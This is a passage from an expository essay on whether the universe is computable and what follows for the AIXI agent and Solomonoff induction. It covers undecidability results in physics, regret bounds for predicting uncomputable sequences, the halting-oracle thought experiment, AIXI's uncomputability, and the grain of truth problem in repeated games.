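The best-known undecidability result in physics does not have the same consequences. It concerns the spectral gap of a material, which is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next one up. A material is gapless if its possible energies continue without a break from the lowest. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles and decide in every case whether the material is gapped or gapless.

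Copeland and Shagrir explain that the proof encodes the halting problem in the material. For any program, one can choose the forces on a two-dimensional lattice so that whether the material has a spectral gap depends on whether the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any such material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The undecidable question is about an infinite lattice. A program can compute the energies of a finite sample to any precision, because they are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and it can simulate any experiment on the sample in the same way. The sample's evolution is therefore computable, and only a question about the infinite limit is undecidable. The result also rules out only a general method that works for all such materials. For any single material, the answer is either "gapped" or "gapless", and a one-line program can print it,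 though we may not know which program is right.

Cubitt and his co-workers also conclude that finite samples of a material can appear gapless at every size up to some enormous one and gapped at every larger size, and that no program can calculate that threshold from the forces in every case. This would mislead a physicist who extrapolated from small samples, but an agent that knew the law and calculated each size in turn would predict the change.

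Several other results have this form. Whether the solar system is stable and whether a motion is periodic are questions about all future times. Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved in 2012 that no algorithm can decide in general whether certain sequences of outcomes can never occur in repeated quantum measurements. Such results challenge the super-bold thesis, although Cubitt and his co-workers admit that their model is highly artificial. None of these results puts a world outside AIXI's class.

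### The argument from Gödel's theorems

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that physics has a layer that no algorithm can reproduce. They imagine a complete theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules of inference, from which spacetime would follow. If the theory is consistent and can express arithmetic, then by Gödel's incompleteness theorems it cannot prove some true statements in its language, including its own consistency. Tarski's theorem implies that it also cannot define truth for its own language.

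They take the unprovable truths to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To cover these, they add a "truth predicate", which certifies true statements and whose axioms no program can list. They call the result a Meta-Theory of Everything and hold that it is realised in nature. They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because any simulation is an algorithm and would leave out these truths. They count the undecidability of the spectral gap, among other results, as empirical support.

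The argument succeeds only if producing a world requires proving every truth about it. Redden (2025) argues in *Provability vs. Execution* that it does not, using Conway's Game of Life as an example. In this game, a fixed rule updates each cell in a grid based on its own state and the states of its neighbours. The grid can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down, but computing the next state only requires applying the rule. Showing that the universe is uncomputable would require finding a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and Redden notes that nobody has found one.

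This reply seems right. Faizal and colleagues assert that the microscopic states of black holes are among the unprovable truths but do not derive this from any theory of black holes. They also misapply a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that a theory cannot prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain limit. They rely on the stronger claim that a theory cannot decide any statement whose own complexity exceeds a certain limit. But every ordinary theory proves "*x* = *x*" for every string *x*, however complex.

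Faizal and colleagues also appeal to John Lucas and Roger Penrose's view that human mathematicians can recognise truths beyond the reach of any formal system. If that were so, and physical processes in the brain did the thinking, the bold thesis would be false. Copeland and Shagrir call Penrose's conjecture highly controversial.

Another reply, the forum essay *Computation Without a Simulator*, accepts much of the argument but objects that a universe could be a computation without running on an outside machine. That is enough for AIXI, which needs only a program that *could* produce its percepts. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), from Against Professional Philosophy, objects that "non-algorithmic understanding" fills a gap in physics with something undefined. Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*,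 had drawn the more modest conclusion from Gödel that there is no way to tell whether a theory is final unless space and time are discrete at the deepest level. This limits what physicists can know about the laws, but the laws might still be computable.

Conversely, *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) concerns a property of quantum systems that an algorithm can decide but that cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

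### What could count as evidence

Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that there was "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, but that calling it true would be premature. Observations cannot test the thesis directly. For any finite record of observations, there is a program that contains the record and prints it, so every record is compatible with a computable law. Every record is also compatible with uncomputable laws, which can match the program's output to the end of the record and differ afterwards.

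More precise measurement can't show whether a constant of nature is computable. However many digits physicists measure, infinitely many computable numbers and infinitely many uncomputable ones fit the result. A reliable laboratory procedure doesn't prove that its results are computable either. *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) has to assume a separate principle to get from reliability to computability, and it limits that principle to laboratory protocols.

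Even if a device solved the halting problem, it would be hard to confirm that it did. Suppose a box takes 1,000 programs and marks each one as halting or never halting. We could check some of the "halting" answers by running the programs, but checking each "never halting" answer would require a mathematical proof.

Even if we knew that all 1,000 answers were correct, there would still be a short computable explanation. A program would need to contain only the number of programs on the list that halt, which takes 10 bits. It would run all 1,000 in parallel until that many had halted, then mark the rest as never halting. For a list of a million programs, the number would take 20 bits.

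This explanation could require an enormous amount of computation. A physicist with a theory of how much computing a box can do might reject it because nothing that fits in the box could work so fast. An agent whose hypotheses have no time limit has no such reason to reject the explanation.

Evidence therefore has to come through physical theories. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) recommends that any claim about the thesis specify a physical theory, since the thesis may hold in one theory and fail in another. We can then use mathematics to determine whether a theory's predictions are computable, and experiments to determine whether the theory is accurate. Copeland and Shagrir report that known physical laws mostly give computable functions, with the wave equation as the well-known exception. This supports the assumption within the range where experimenters have tested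 those laws. A well-tested theory that allowed machines like Németi's would count against the assumption.

For an agent with a finite life, the assumption that its environment is stochastically computable excludes almost nothing. If the agent receives at most *N* percepts, a program can contain a finite table that gives the probability of every possible history to any chosen precision. The agent's world is then computable for all practical purposes, even if the laws of physics are not. But with two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, the table for 100 steps has 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰, and the error bounds from a program of that length would be worthless. The assumption is useful to such an agent only if a short program gives nearly the right probabilities. The success of physical theories that fit on a few pages is good evidence that one does, at least for the phenomena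 they cover.

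## Worlds with uncomputable laws and how much can still be predicted

If physics contains an uncomputable law, no hypothesis in AIXI's class is exactly true. The same was true in the three-coin example, where the agent's forecasts stayed wrong forever. But AIXI's class contains every computable law, and some of these may approximate the uncomputable one closely. Depending on the uncomputable law, the universal mixture may lose only a few dozen extra bits over a million observations, or do no better than guessing.

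### A guarantee that does not mention the true law

In the three-coin example, the agent's total loss stayed within a constant of its best hypothesis's, although no hypothesis was true. Because of dominance, the universal mixture has the same guarantee relative to any computable predictor ρ. For every string *x*,

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\rho(x)+K(\rho).$$

The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss in bits. An observer who forecasts every symbol with probability 1/2 loses one bit per symbol. The mixture's regret is its loss minus that of ρ, and it never exceeds the length of the shortest program for ρ. If a 200-bit program forecasts some process well, the mixture loses at most 200 bits more than that program, however long the process runs.

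The earlier bound applied to forecasting errors averaged over the strings that a computable law produces. Sterkenburg emphasises that this bound holds on each individual sequence. It also holds for any lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ, meaning one that comes from a program that may stop producing output.

The guarantee covers total loss, so it only partly constrains individual forecasts. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's forecasts may not converge to the symbols that actually appear, even when some computable predictor's forecasts do.

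### A coin with an uncomputable bias

A coin can have a bias *p* that is close to 0.6 but whose later binary digits encode which programs halt. No program can compute *p*, so the coin's law is outside the class. Hutter shows that the mixture still predicts such a coin well. The proof compares the mixture with a computable predictor, such as the earlier coin rule, (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which a short program can apply without information about *p*.

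Let μ(*x*) be the coin's probability for a particular string of *n* tosses with *y* heads, and ρ(*x*) the rule's. Multiplying the rule's forecasts together shows that ρ(*x*) is 1 divided by *n* + 1 and by the number of strings with *y* heads. The coin gives all those strings the same probability, so

$$\frac{\mu(x)}{\rho(x)}=(n+1)\cdot\Pr(\text{exactly }y\text{ heads in }n\text{ tosses}).$$

In a million tosses of this coin, no exact number of heads has a probability above about 1/1,228. The ratio is therefore at most about 814 for every possible string, and the natural logarithm of 814 is 6.7. Adding the mixture's regret relative to the rule gives

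$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\ \le\ 6.7+K(\rho)\ln 2.$$

After a million tosses, the mixture has therefore lost at most about 7 nats more than an observer who knew *p*, plus a constant. (A nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The 7 nats come from a term that grows like ½ ln *n*, because the probability of the most likely number of heads shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. By comparison, the agent with three wrong coins lost about 20,100 nats over the same number of tosses.

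The mixture does so much better because it contains computable coins with biases as close to *p* as we like. A million tosses determine *p* only to within about a thousandth, and a number that precise takes about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to write down. The number of digits of *p* needed grows very slowly as the tosses continue.

If the program for the rule takes 100 bits, the expected total squared error over the first million forecasts is at most about 38. On average, at most about 3,800 of those forecasts are therefore off by more than 0.1. Each tenfold increase in the number of tosses raises this limit of 3,800 by about 58. If the coin's bias were computable, the bound would stop growing.

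Since ½ ln *n* grows without limit, the bound does not prove that the forecasts converge to *p*, but another argument shows that they do for almost every bias. If *p* is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the coin is then tossed repeatedly, the results follow the law of the rule ρ exactly. That law is computable, so with probability 1 the mixture's forecasts approach the rule's, which approach *p*. The biases for which the forecasts fail to converge must therefore have total length zero. Nearly all the biases for which they do converge are uncomputable, because only countably many numbers are computable.

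Hutter's argument works for any uncomputable law if some computable predictor's expected extra loss grows more slowly than the number of observations. The mixture then predicts as well as that predictor, up to a constant.

### The halting box and Chaitin's Ω

A box goes through a list of all programs in order, printing 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this sequence. But as with the box of 1,000 answers, the number of halting programs among the first *n* is enough to recover all *n* answers. For a million answers, specifying *n* takes about 20 bits, and specifying how many of the programs halt takes about 20 more. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most about 40 bits, plus a constant and a little more to mark where the numbers end, compared with a million bits for an observer who always forecasts 1/2.

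We can check this estimate against a lemma that Janis Barzdins proved in 1968. It applies to any set whose members a program can list, such as the set of halting programs. We write a 1 for every number in the set and a 0 for every other number. According to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, the lemma limits the complexity of the first *n* bits to log₂ *n* plus a constant if *n* is already known. If *n* is not known, the limit is 2 log₂ *n* plus a constant. According to *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), Kummer found a set whose first *n* bits have a complexity within a constant of 2 log₂ *n* for infinitely many *n*.

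Those figures are for programs that print exactly *n* bits and stop. A forecaster can do better because the answers keep arriving, so it doesn't have to specify *n*. For each *k*, one group of hypotheses covers the first 2ᵏ programs, with one hypothesis for each possible number of halting programs among them. Group *k* has a total weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), divided equally among its hypotheses. The first million answers fall within group 20, where the correct hypothesis has a weight of about 1/420 times 2⁻²⁰. The mixture's loss is then at most about 29 bits plus a constant. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the mixture makes at most about 29 wrong guesses in a million, plus the same constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) likewise gives log₂ *n* as the limit on the information in the first *n* answers.

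No computable forecaster can match this for every list of programs. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* describes a set of the same type whose first *n* bits have a description of about log₂ *n* bits. But if a program must unpack the description within a computable time limit, the shortest description grows in proportion to *n*, whatever the limit. A computable forecaster with a small loss would provide a short description that could be unpacked within such a limit, so every computable forecaster's loss on this sequence must also grow in proportion to *n*.

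The mixture avoids this limit because it includes programs that may stop producing output. A hypothesis that overestimates the number of halting programs runs forever without finding the last of them, and no general method can detect this. Such programs are in the class only because no program can filter them out, but here including them greatly improves the forecasts. Nobody can use this improvement in practice, because the mixture's forecasts are themselves uncomputable.

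The mixture's loss on the halting box still grows without limit. If the loss stayed below some fixed number of bits, a universal machine with a random tape would have a positive probability of printing the whole sequence. By the 1956 theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues, an ordinary program could then print it too.

Another uncomputable sequence, the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, gives the mixture almost nothing to learn. Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when it reads its program from a random tape, where no complete program is the beginning of another. The first 20 digits of Ω determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. One can run all programs in parallel, adding 2 to the power −ℓ whenever a program of length ℓ halts, until the total reaches the number given by those 20 digits. Ω is less than 2⁻²⁰ above that number, so no further program of 20 bits or fewer can halt,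 because it would add at least 2⁻²⁰ and push the total past Ω.

A program with access to either the digits of Ω or the answers of the halting box could therefore compute the other. But Ω encodes this information as densely as possible. Its first million digits have a complexity of at least 999,971 bits, less a constant, by a bound in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*. Ω is also random in Martin-Löf's sense, so the mixture never gains more than a constant number of bits over an observer who gives every digit a probability of 1/2.

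### A sequence built against the mixture

Putnam's construction, applied to the universal mixture, produces an uncomputable sequence. Each bit is the one to which the mixture assigns lower probability, so the mixture predicts every bit wrongly.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), a mailing-list discussion, offers this sequence as a case where a trivial program beats the mixture. The program always guesses 0, so it is right whenever the mixture guesses 1. This happens about half the time, whereas the mixture is never right. The mixture gives the first *n* bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which makes the sequence Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, and in every such sequence the share of zeros tends to 1/2.

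Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, replied that logarithmic loss gives a very different picture, and expected the mixture's forecasts to drift towards 1/2. The regret guarantee confirms this. Write the mixture's forecast for the bit that actually appears at step *t* as 1/2 − δₜ, where δₜ is never negative. The loss at that step is at least 1 + 2δₜ/ln 2 bits. If a program for the fair coin's law takes 20 bits, the mixture's total loss after *n* steps is at most *n* + 20. Therefore

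$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta_t\ \le\ \frac{20\ln 2}{2}\approx 6.9.$$

The mixture assigns the bit that comes next a probability below 1/2 at every step, but the shortfalls add up to less than 7 over the whole infinite sequence.

How much this matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Suppose a bookmaker sells 51-cent tickets on either bit, and a ticket pays a dollar if its bit comes next. The agent buys a ticket only when it gives a bit a probability above 0.51. This requires δₜ to exceed 0.01, which can happen at most 693 times, so the agent loses at most about 353 dollars in total, even if the betting never ends. If the tickets cost exactly 50 cents, the agent may buy one at every step and lose every time, because even the smallest lean towards the wrong bit is then enough to make it buy.

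An agent that has to guess can limit its errors by guessing at random, with probabilities equal to its forecasts (rescaled to add up to 1). Because the sequence depends on the forecasts but not on the agent's random choices, the agent is then wrong only slightly more than half the time. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an opponent can make any deterministic decision procedure fail every time if the opponent knows the procedure. The example therefore does not reveal a weakness specific to the universal mixture.

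### Patterns in a lawless sequence

Many uncomputable worlds would presumably have some regularities. A simple model is a sequence such as 001100001100…, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, so the sequence as a whole may follow no computable law. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, and an ideal predictor should too.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) explain why this matters for learning from examples. Suppose a program has to recognise handwritten characters from a series of images, each followed by its correct label. A simple rule may give the label for any image, even if no simple or computable law produces the images. Hutter posed the question in 2004, and attempts to answer it failed for six years.

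The regret guarantee alone does not ensure that the mixture learns to predict the even bits. We can compare the mixture with a program that gives each odd bit probability 1/2 and then predicts that the next bit will match it. The mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most a constant. If the odd bits look like coin flips, the mixture can't predict them better than the program does, so it must predict the even bits almost perfectly. But if the odd bits have some uncomputable structure that the mixture partly learns, its loss could be thousands of bits lower than the program's on the odd bits and thousands of bits higher on the even bits without violating the guarantee.

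Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture, whose forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1, does learn the pattern. The probability it gives to the correct bit at even positions tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are. The same holds for any pattern if a program can always determine, from the bits so far, whether the pattern fixes the next bit and, if so, its value.

The proof concerns the programs that break the pattern at a given step. Because a break is recognisable, we can cut off each program's output at the first one, which gives a program that prints exactly the string up to that point and then stops. The mixture's probability for a break is therefore comparable to the probability that a random program prints a particular string of that length and then stops. As the string grows, this becomes negligible relative to the probability that a random program prints the string, whether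 or not it then continues. This last fact comes from an unpublished result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky.

The raw mixture can fail on the same pattern. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability the mixture gives to the correct even bit does not tend to 1. This happens because, at infinitely many steps, the mixture gives substantial probability to the sequence ending.

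The following procedure finds a string after which the mixture assigns a high probability to the sequence ending. It starts with a number *n* and the empty string. It approximates the mixture from below, and whenever the probability of one extension rises above 2⁻ⁿ, it extends the string with the other bit. Each step removes more than 2⁻ⁿ from the remaining probability, so the procedure stops after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Both extensions of the final string have probabilities of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The string itself has a much higher probability, at least about 1/*n*² up to a constant factor, because a program needs only *n* to produce it. For large *n*, the mixture therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to nothing following the string. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives the required sequence.

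This was unexpected, because other results about predicting with the mixture had not depended on normalisation. The unnormalised forecast for the correct bit still stays above some positive constant, while the forecast for the wrong bit tends to 0, so an observer who compares the two will eventually choose correctly.

### How fast the mixture learns a pattern

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the errors on the predictable bits have a finite sum, as they do when the whole sequence is computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that the sum can be infinite. For the repeated-bits pattern, there is a sequence whose errors up to step *N* sum to at least a constant times log *N* / log log *N*, for infinitely many *N*. This bound grows very slowly, but without limit.

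The paper also proves that the sum of the squared errors is always finite, as is the sum for any power above 1. The normalised mixture therefore makes only finitely many errors larger than any fixed size, such as 0.1. This gives a new proof that the mixture learns such patterns, which was useful because the original proof relies on a 2010 result of which no public version could be found.

The known error bounds are weak, however. If a *k*-bit program describes the pattern, the bound on the sum of squared errors is proportional to *k*⁴ times 4 to the power *k*. For *k* = 20, the second factor alone is about a trillion. For a fully computable sequence with a 20-bit program, even the sum of the unsquared errors is at most about 14, plus a small correction. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth is necessary.

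The proof turns the problem into a game on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on strings, totaling at most 1, which represent the probability that the mixture gives to breaking the pattern at each point. Bob sends a total probability of at most 1 down the branches, and can increase a string's share but never reduce it. Along every branch, Bob wants to keep the sum of Alice's weights, each divided by his share at that string, below some limit.

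If Bob knew all of Alice's weights beforehand, he could keep within a limit of 1. But suppose he doesn't, and Alice starts by placing 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To stay within the limit, Bob must give 0 a share of at least 1/2. If he gives it more, Alice places her remaining 1/2 on the string 1, where Bob has less than 1/2 left, so the ratio there exceeds 1. If he gives it exactly 1/2, all of that must go to 00. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01, and the ratios along that branch add up to at least 5/4. A program that approximates probabilities from below has the same problem, because it must commit probability before its computation shows where more will be needed.

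For learning from labelled examples, Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a much better bound. If a *k*-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most proportional to *k*³ times a power of log *k*. The bound doesn't depend on how complex the examples are. One of their illustrations is telling colour films from black-and-white ones. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic probability law for films would be enormously complex.

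The slowly diverging sum can affect beliefs about the distant future. Suppose two people have seen the sun rise every day, and one of them also has a black box that prints a new bit each day. Both predict with the universal mixture, and both come to think it very unlikely that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. But for certain sequences of bits, the daily probabilities of failure given by the person with the box add up to infinity. If each day's forecast takes the box's bits as given, this person assigns probability 0 to the sun rising forever, while the other person's probability that it will tends to 1.

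Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that every such sequence is uncomputable, and that any computable law produces one with probability zero. The problem also disappears if the predictor receives the box's bits as inputs instead of forecasting them. The errors on the remaining bits then have a finite sum. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, so lawless actions do no harm, but it must forecast all of its percepts, including any lawless part.

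Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the mixture also learns patterns that determine only the probabilities of some bits, such as every second bit repeating the one before it nine times out of ten.

### Can the agent believe in a halting oracle?

Dai (2005) argued in *is induction unformalizable?* that the universal mixture leaves out something essential to learning from experience. In his thought experiment, aliens offer to sell boxes that answer any question about whether a program halts. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake. But an AI that protects Earth from fraud, and reasons with the universal mixture, forbids the sale. It gives zero probability to the existence of a halting oracle, so it attributes every correct answer to chance.

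Dai is right that the mixture gives probability 0 to the claim that the box will answer correctly about every program, however many correct answers the box has already given. By contrast, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 as more black ravens are seen.

But the mixture can still learn the box's answers for programs of limited length. Suppose the scientists ask only about programs of up to 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these, so the number that halt can be written in at most 1,001 bits. A hypothesis that contains this number answers every such question correctly, and if it reads the questions as inputs, their order makes no difference. With the same weights as for the halting box, the mixture makes at most about 1,020 wrong guesses plus a constant, however long the questions continue. If the scientists move on to programs of 2,000 bits, it makes at most about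 a thousand more.

The AI would therefore come to rely on the box for programs of any given length. It would attribute the box's success to a stored number and an enormous computation, and the number would have to be longer for longer programs. A person who believed in the oracle would make the same forecasts sooner. The difference in belief would eventually stop mattering to a buyer who only asks about programs below some length.

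The AI can also use the box to predict other things. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, a LessWrong post, argues that induction relies on our methods of reasoning being computable, not on the universe being computable. A person who trusts the box and reasons from its answers follows a computable strategy. The mixture contains that strategy, so its forecasts lose at most a constant number of bits more than that person's.

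*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, also on LessWrong, describes an apparent counterexample. Aliens hand over a sheet of paper that they claim shows the first thousand digits of Ω, and people verify the digits one at a time over generations. According to the post, the mixture would give the next digit on the sheet only a 50 per cent chance of being correct, no matter how many earlier digits had proved correct.

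That would be true if the AI had never seen the sheet, but once it has read the sheet, each verified digit repeats one already in its data. A simple program could treat the sheet's thousand digits as fair coin flips and then predict the same digits again. The mixture can beat this program on the sheet itself by at most a constant, because Ω is random. The regret guarantee therefore limits the mixture's total loss on the verified digits to a constant, whatever the sheet's length, so the mixture soon assigns a high probability to the next digit matching.

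In a reply to Dai's original message, Hal Finney (2005, *Re*) asked how well anyone could test such a box, since the aliens might only have an efficient method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A box using that method could pass many of the tests people can run, so caution about the aliens' claim is not obviously a mistake.

Dai points out that adding programs that can consult a halting oracle does not repair the mixture. The aliens could then sell a box that determines which of those programs halt, and the new mixture would give this box zero probability. Dai also tried weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in set theory, where a description need not specify how to compute the object. This fails for a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory because, by Tarski's theorem, such a device has no description in set theory.

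Dai's 2009 version needs only a probability distribution *P* over whole numbers. The phrase "the smallest number to which *P* gives a probability below some extremely small threshold" is a short description of a number. A distribution that favoured everything with a short description would give that number a fairly high probability, but *P* gives it an extremely low one. This is not a contradiction for the universal mixture, because no program can find the number from the description. But the argument shows that no well-defined distribution can favour everything that has a short description. Like Putnam's, it is a diagonal argument that applies again to any replacement.

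*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later collection of Dai's arguments, raises the question of whether the mixture might be "good enough" for practical purposes anyway. The regret guarantee supports this for forecasts measured by logarithmic loss, as long as the competing predictors are computable. The guarantee would not apply against someone who could reason with the help of uncomputable physics that the mixture had no access to.

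Guarantees are harder to obtain for decisions than for predictions, even when the competitor follows a computable policy. In the 2009 discussion, Dai describes a sequence of runs of ones, each followed by a single 0, with run lengths given by the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. At each step the agent can bet on 0, which pays 1 if a 0 appears, or bet on 1, which always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who recognises the sequence can prove that zeros are too rare to be worth betting on, and bets on 1 every time. The mixture keeps assigning 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at steps with a short description, such as when a run reaches twice the length of the last one. The agent bets on 0 at those steps and gets nothing. Dai concludes that the agent's total shortfall grows without limit, although these losing bets become extremely rare.

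## Worlds that contain another agent of the same kind

AIXI can learn to predict any opponent whose actions a program can produce, however well it plays, because a computable opponent makes for a computable environment. But no program can produce the actions of a second AIXI, so a world that contains one is generally outside the class of environments the first AIXI considers, even if everything else in that world is computable.

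### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after every history. An environment could then run this program and give reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after the agent first deviates. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it a positive weight *w*.

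In this environment AIXI receives only zeros. As in the corridor example, its estimate of its own policy's value tends to 0, while it always values a departure at *w* or more. At some step it must therefore value departing more than continuing. AIXI would then depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes what AIXI does.

AIXI's actions are not lower semicomputable either. If a program could eventually confirm the right action after any history, one could compute the action by waiting for the confirmation.

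Leike and Hutter work out how uncomputable AIXI is. A program can approximate the value of each action in the limit. If one action is better than the others, the program's choice eventually settles on it. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, and the choice may never settle. Either action would do, but the program cannot detect the tie. If a small loss is allowed, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate leads by some fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

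A second difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an endless future, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop, and another gives 0.01, after which the percepts continue forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action. As with the silent programs in the mixture, no method is guaranteed to settle on whether the percepts will continue. Leike and Hutter therefore propose a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives.

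Leike and Hutter's results use a hierarchy of computability levels. Level 2 contains what a program can compute in the limit, or equivalently with a halting oracle. Level 3 contains what a program can compute with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have a halting oracle, and so on. The table gives the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter can place each version.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | An action within a small margin of the best |
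|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
| Endless future, original definition | level 4 | level 3 |
| Endless future, recursive definition | level 3 | level 2 |

For some universal machines, AIXI under the original definition is not limit-computable even with the margin. The first row describes a single program that must work for every lifetime. For one fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table that some program contains.

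### Two AIXIs in one world

Suppose two AIXIs interact, so that the first one's actions determine the second one's percepts, including its rewards, and the second one's actions appear in the first one's percepts. Any program that computed the first agent's environment could also compute the second agent's reply to any series of percepts, which Leike and Hutter's argument rules out. Widening the class to lower semicomputable semimeasures still excludes this environment. It never stops producing percepts, so its law is a measure, and every lower semicomputable measure is computable.

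Meulemans and colleagues reach the same conclusion for whole universes, in which one law covers both the agent and its surroundings. If a universe contains a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, that universe is not among the agent's hypotheses.

One exception is an AIXI that does nothing forever because of a dogmatic prior, since a program can easily imitate it. But in general the first agent gives no weight to the true environment, so the theorem that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities doesn't apply. Measured by total loss, it still forecasts its percepts nearly as well as any computable predictor does, but this guarantee is of little use against an opponent that chooses its moves by predicting the agent's.

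If the world is stochastically computable, as AIXI assumes, then it contains no AIXI, and every opponent in it is computable. The theory therefore cannot describe an encounter between two of its own ideal agents.

### Why a larger class does not simply help

Adding the second agent to the class of hypotheses does not solve the problem, because it changes the mixture and therefore the best policy under it. To be of the same kind, the second agent must then follow this new policy, which is not the one that was added.

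*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose the class contains, for every *t*, the policy that cooperates until step *t* or until the opponent defects, and defects forever after. A Bayesian player who believes that the opponent follows one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This policy is also in the class, so two such players each give positive weight to the other's policy.

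Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this arrangement. After the player's first defection, every opponent will defect in the next round, but tit-for-tat will cooperate again if the player does. With a discount factor of 0.9, and compared with defecting forever, cooperating for two rounds lowers the player's payoff by 0.475 against an opponent that keeps defecting, while returning to cooperation for good raises it by 4.25 against tit-for-tat. Trying to restore cooperation is worthwhile if the player gives tit-for-tat a weight above about 10 per cent. But no policy in the enlarged class defects first and cooperates later, so the best response is no longer in the class. Adding that policy would again change the players' beliefs and best responses.

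A halting oracle doesn't break the cycle, because a machine with one can predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another machine with the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same mismatch for prediction, which recurs with every stronger deterministic oracle because the new mixture's forecasts are limit-computable with the oracle but not computable with it.

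The class of all possible policies is no use either, because it is uncountable.

### What game theorists had found

Economists had met the same problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, holds independent beliefs about each opponent's policy, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. Players don't have to know their opponents' payoffs or assume that their opponents are rational. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only its own policy, and in an approximate one, no player could gain more than some small ε by doing so.

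Kalai and Lehrer needed the absolute continuity condition of Blackwell and Dubins, which makes each player's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. They left open which beliefs could satisfy it. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that class. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), it took 22 years to find the first nontrivial class.

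In the meantime several results suggested that there might be none. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for a family of repeated games, no class of policies has all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every policy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
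- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict arises in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic policy π. Both players see the same history, so the first player could win every round by showing whatever π is about to show, which is a simple variation on π. If the second player learned to predict this, it would show the other side, so π would not have been its best response.

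Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies. With probability 1, rational players then neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium. A rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, which has probability zero after the perturbation. So the players don't randomise, and either they fail to predict each other or one of them irrationally fails to exploit the other's predictable moves.

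### An oracle that may toss a coin

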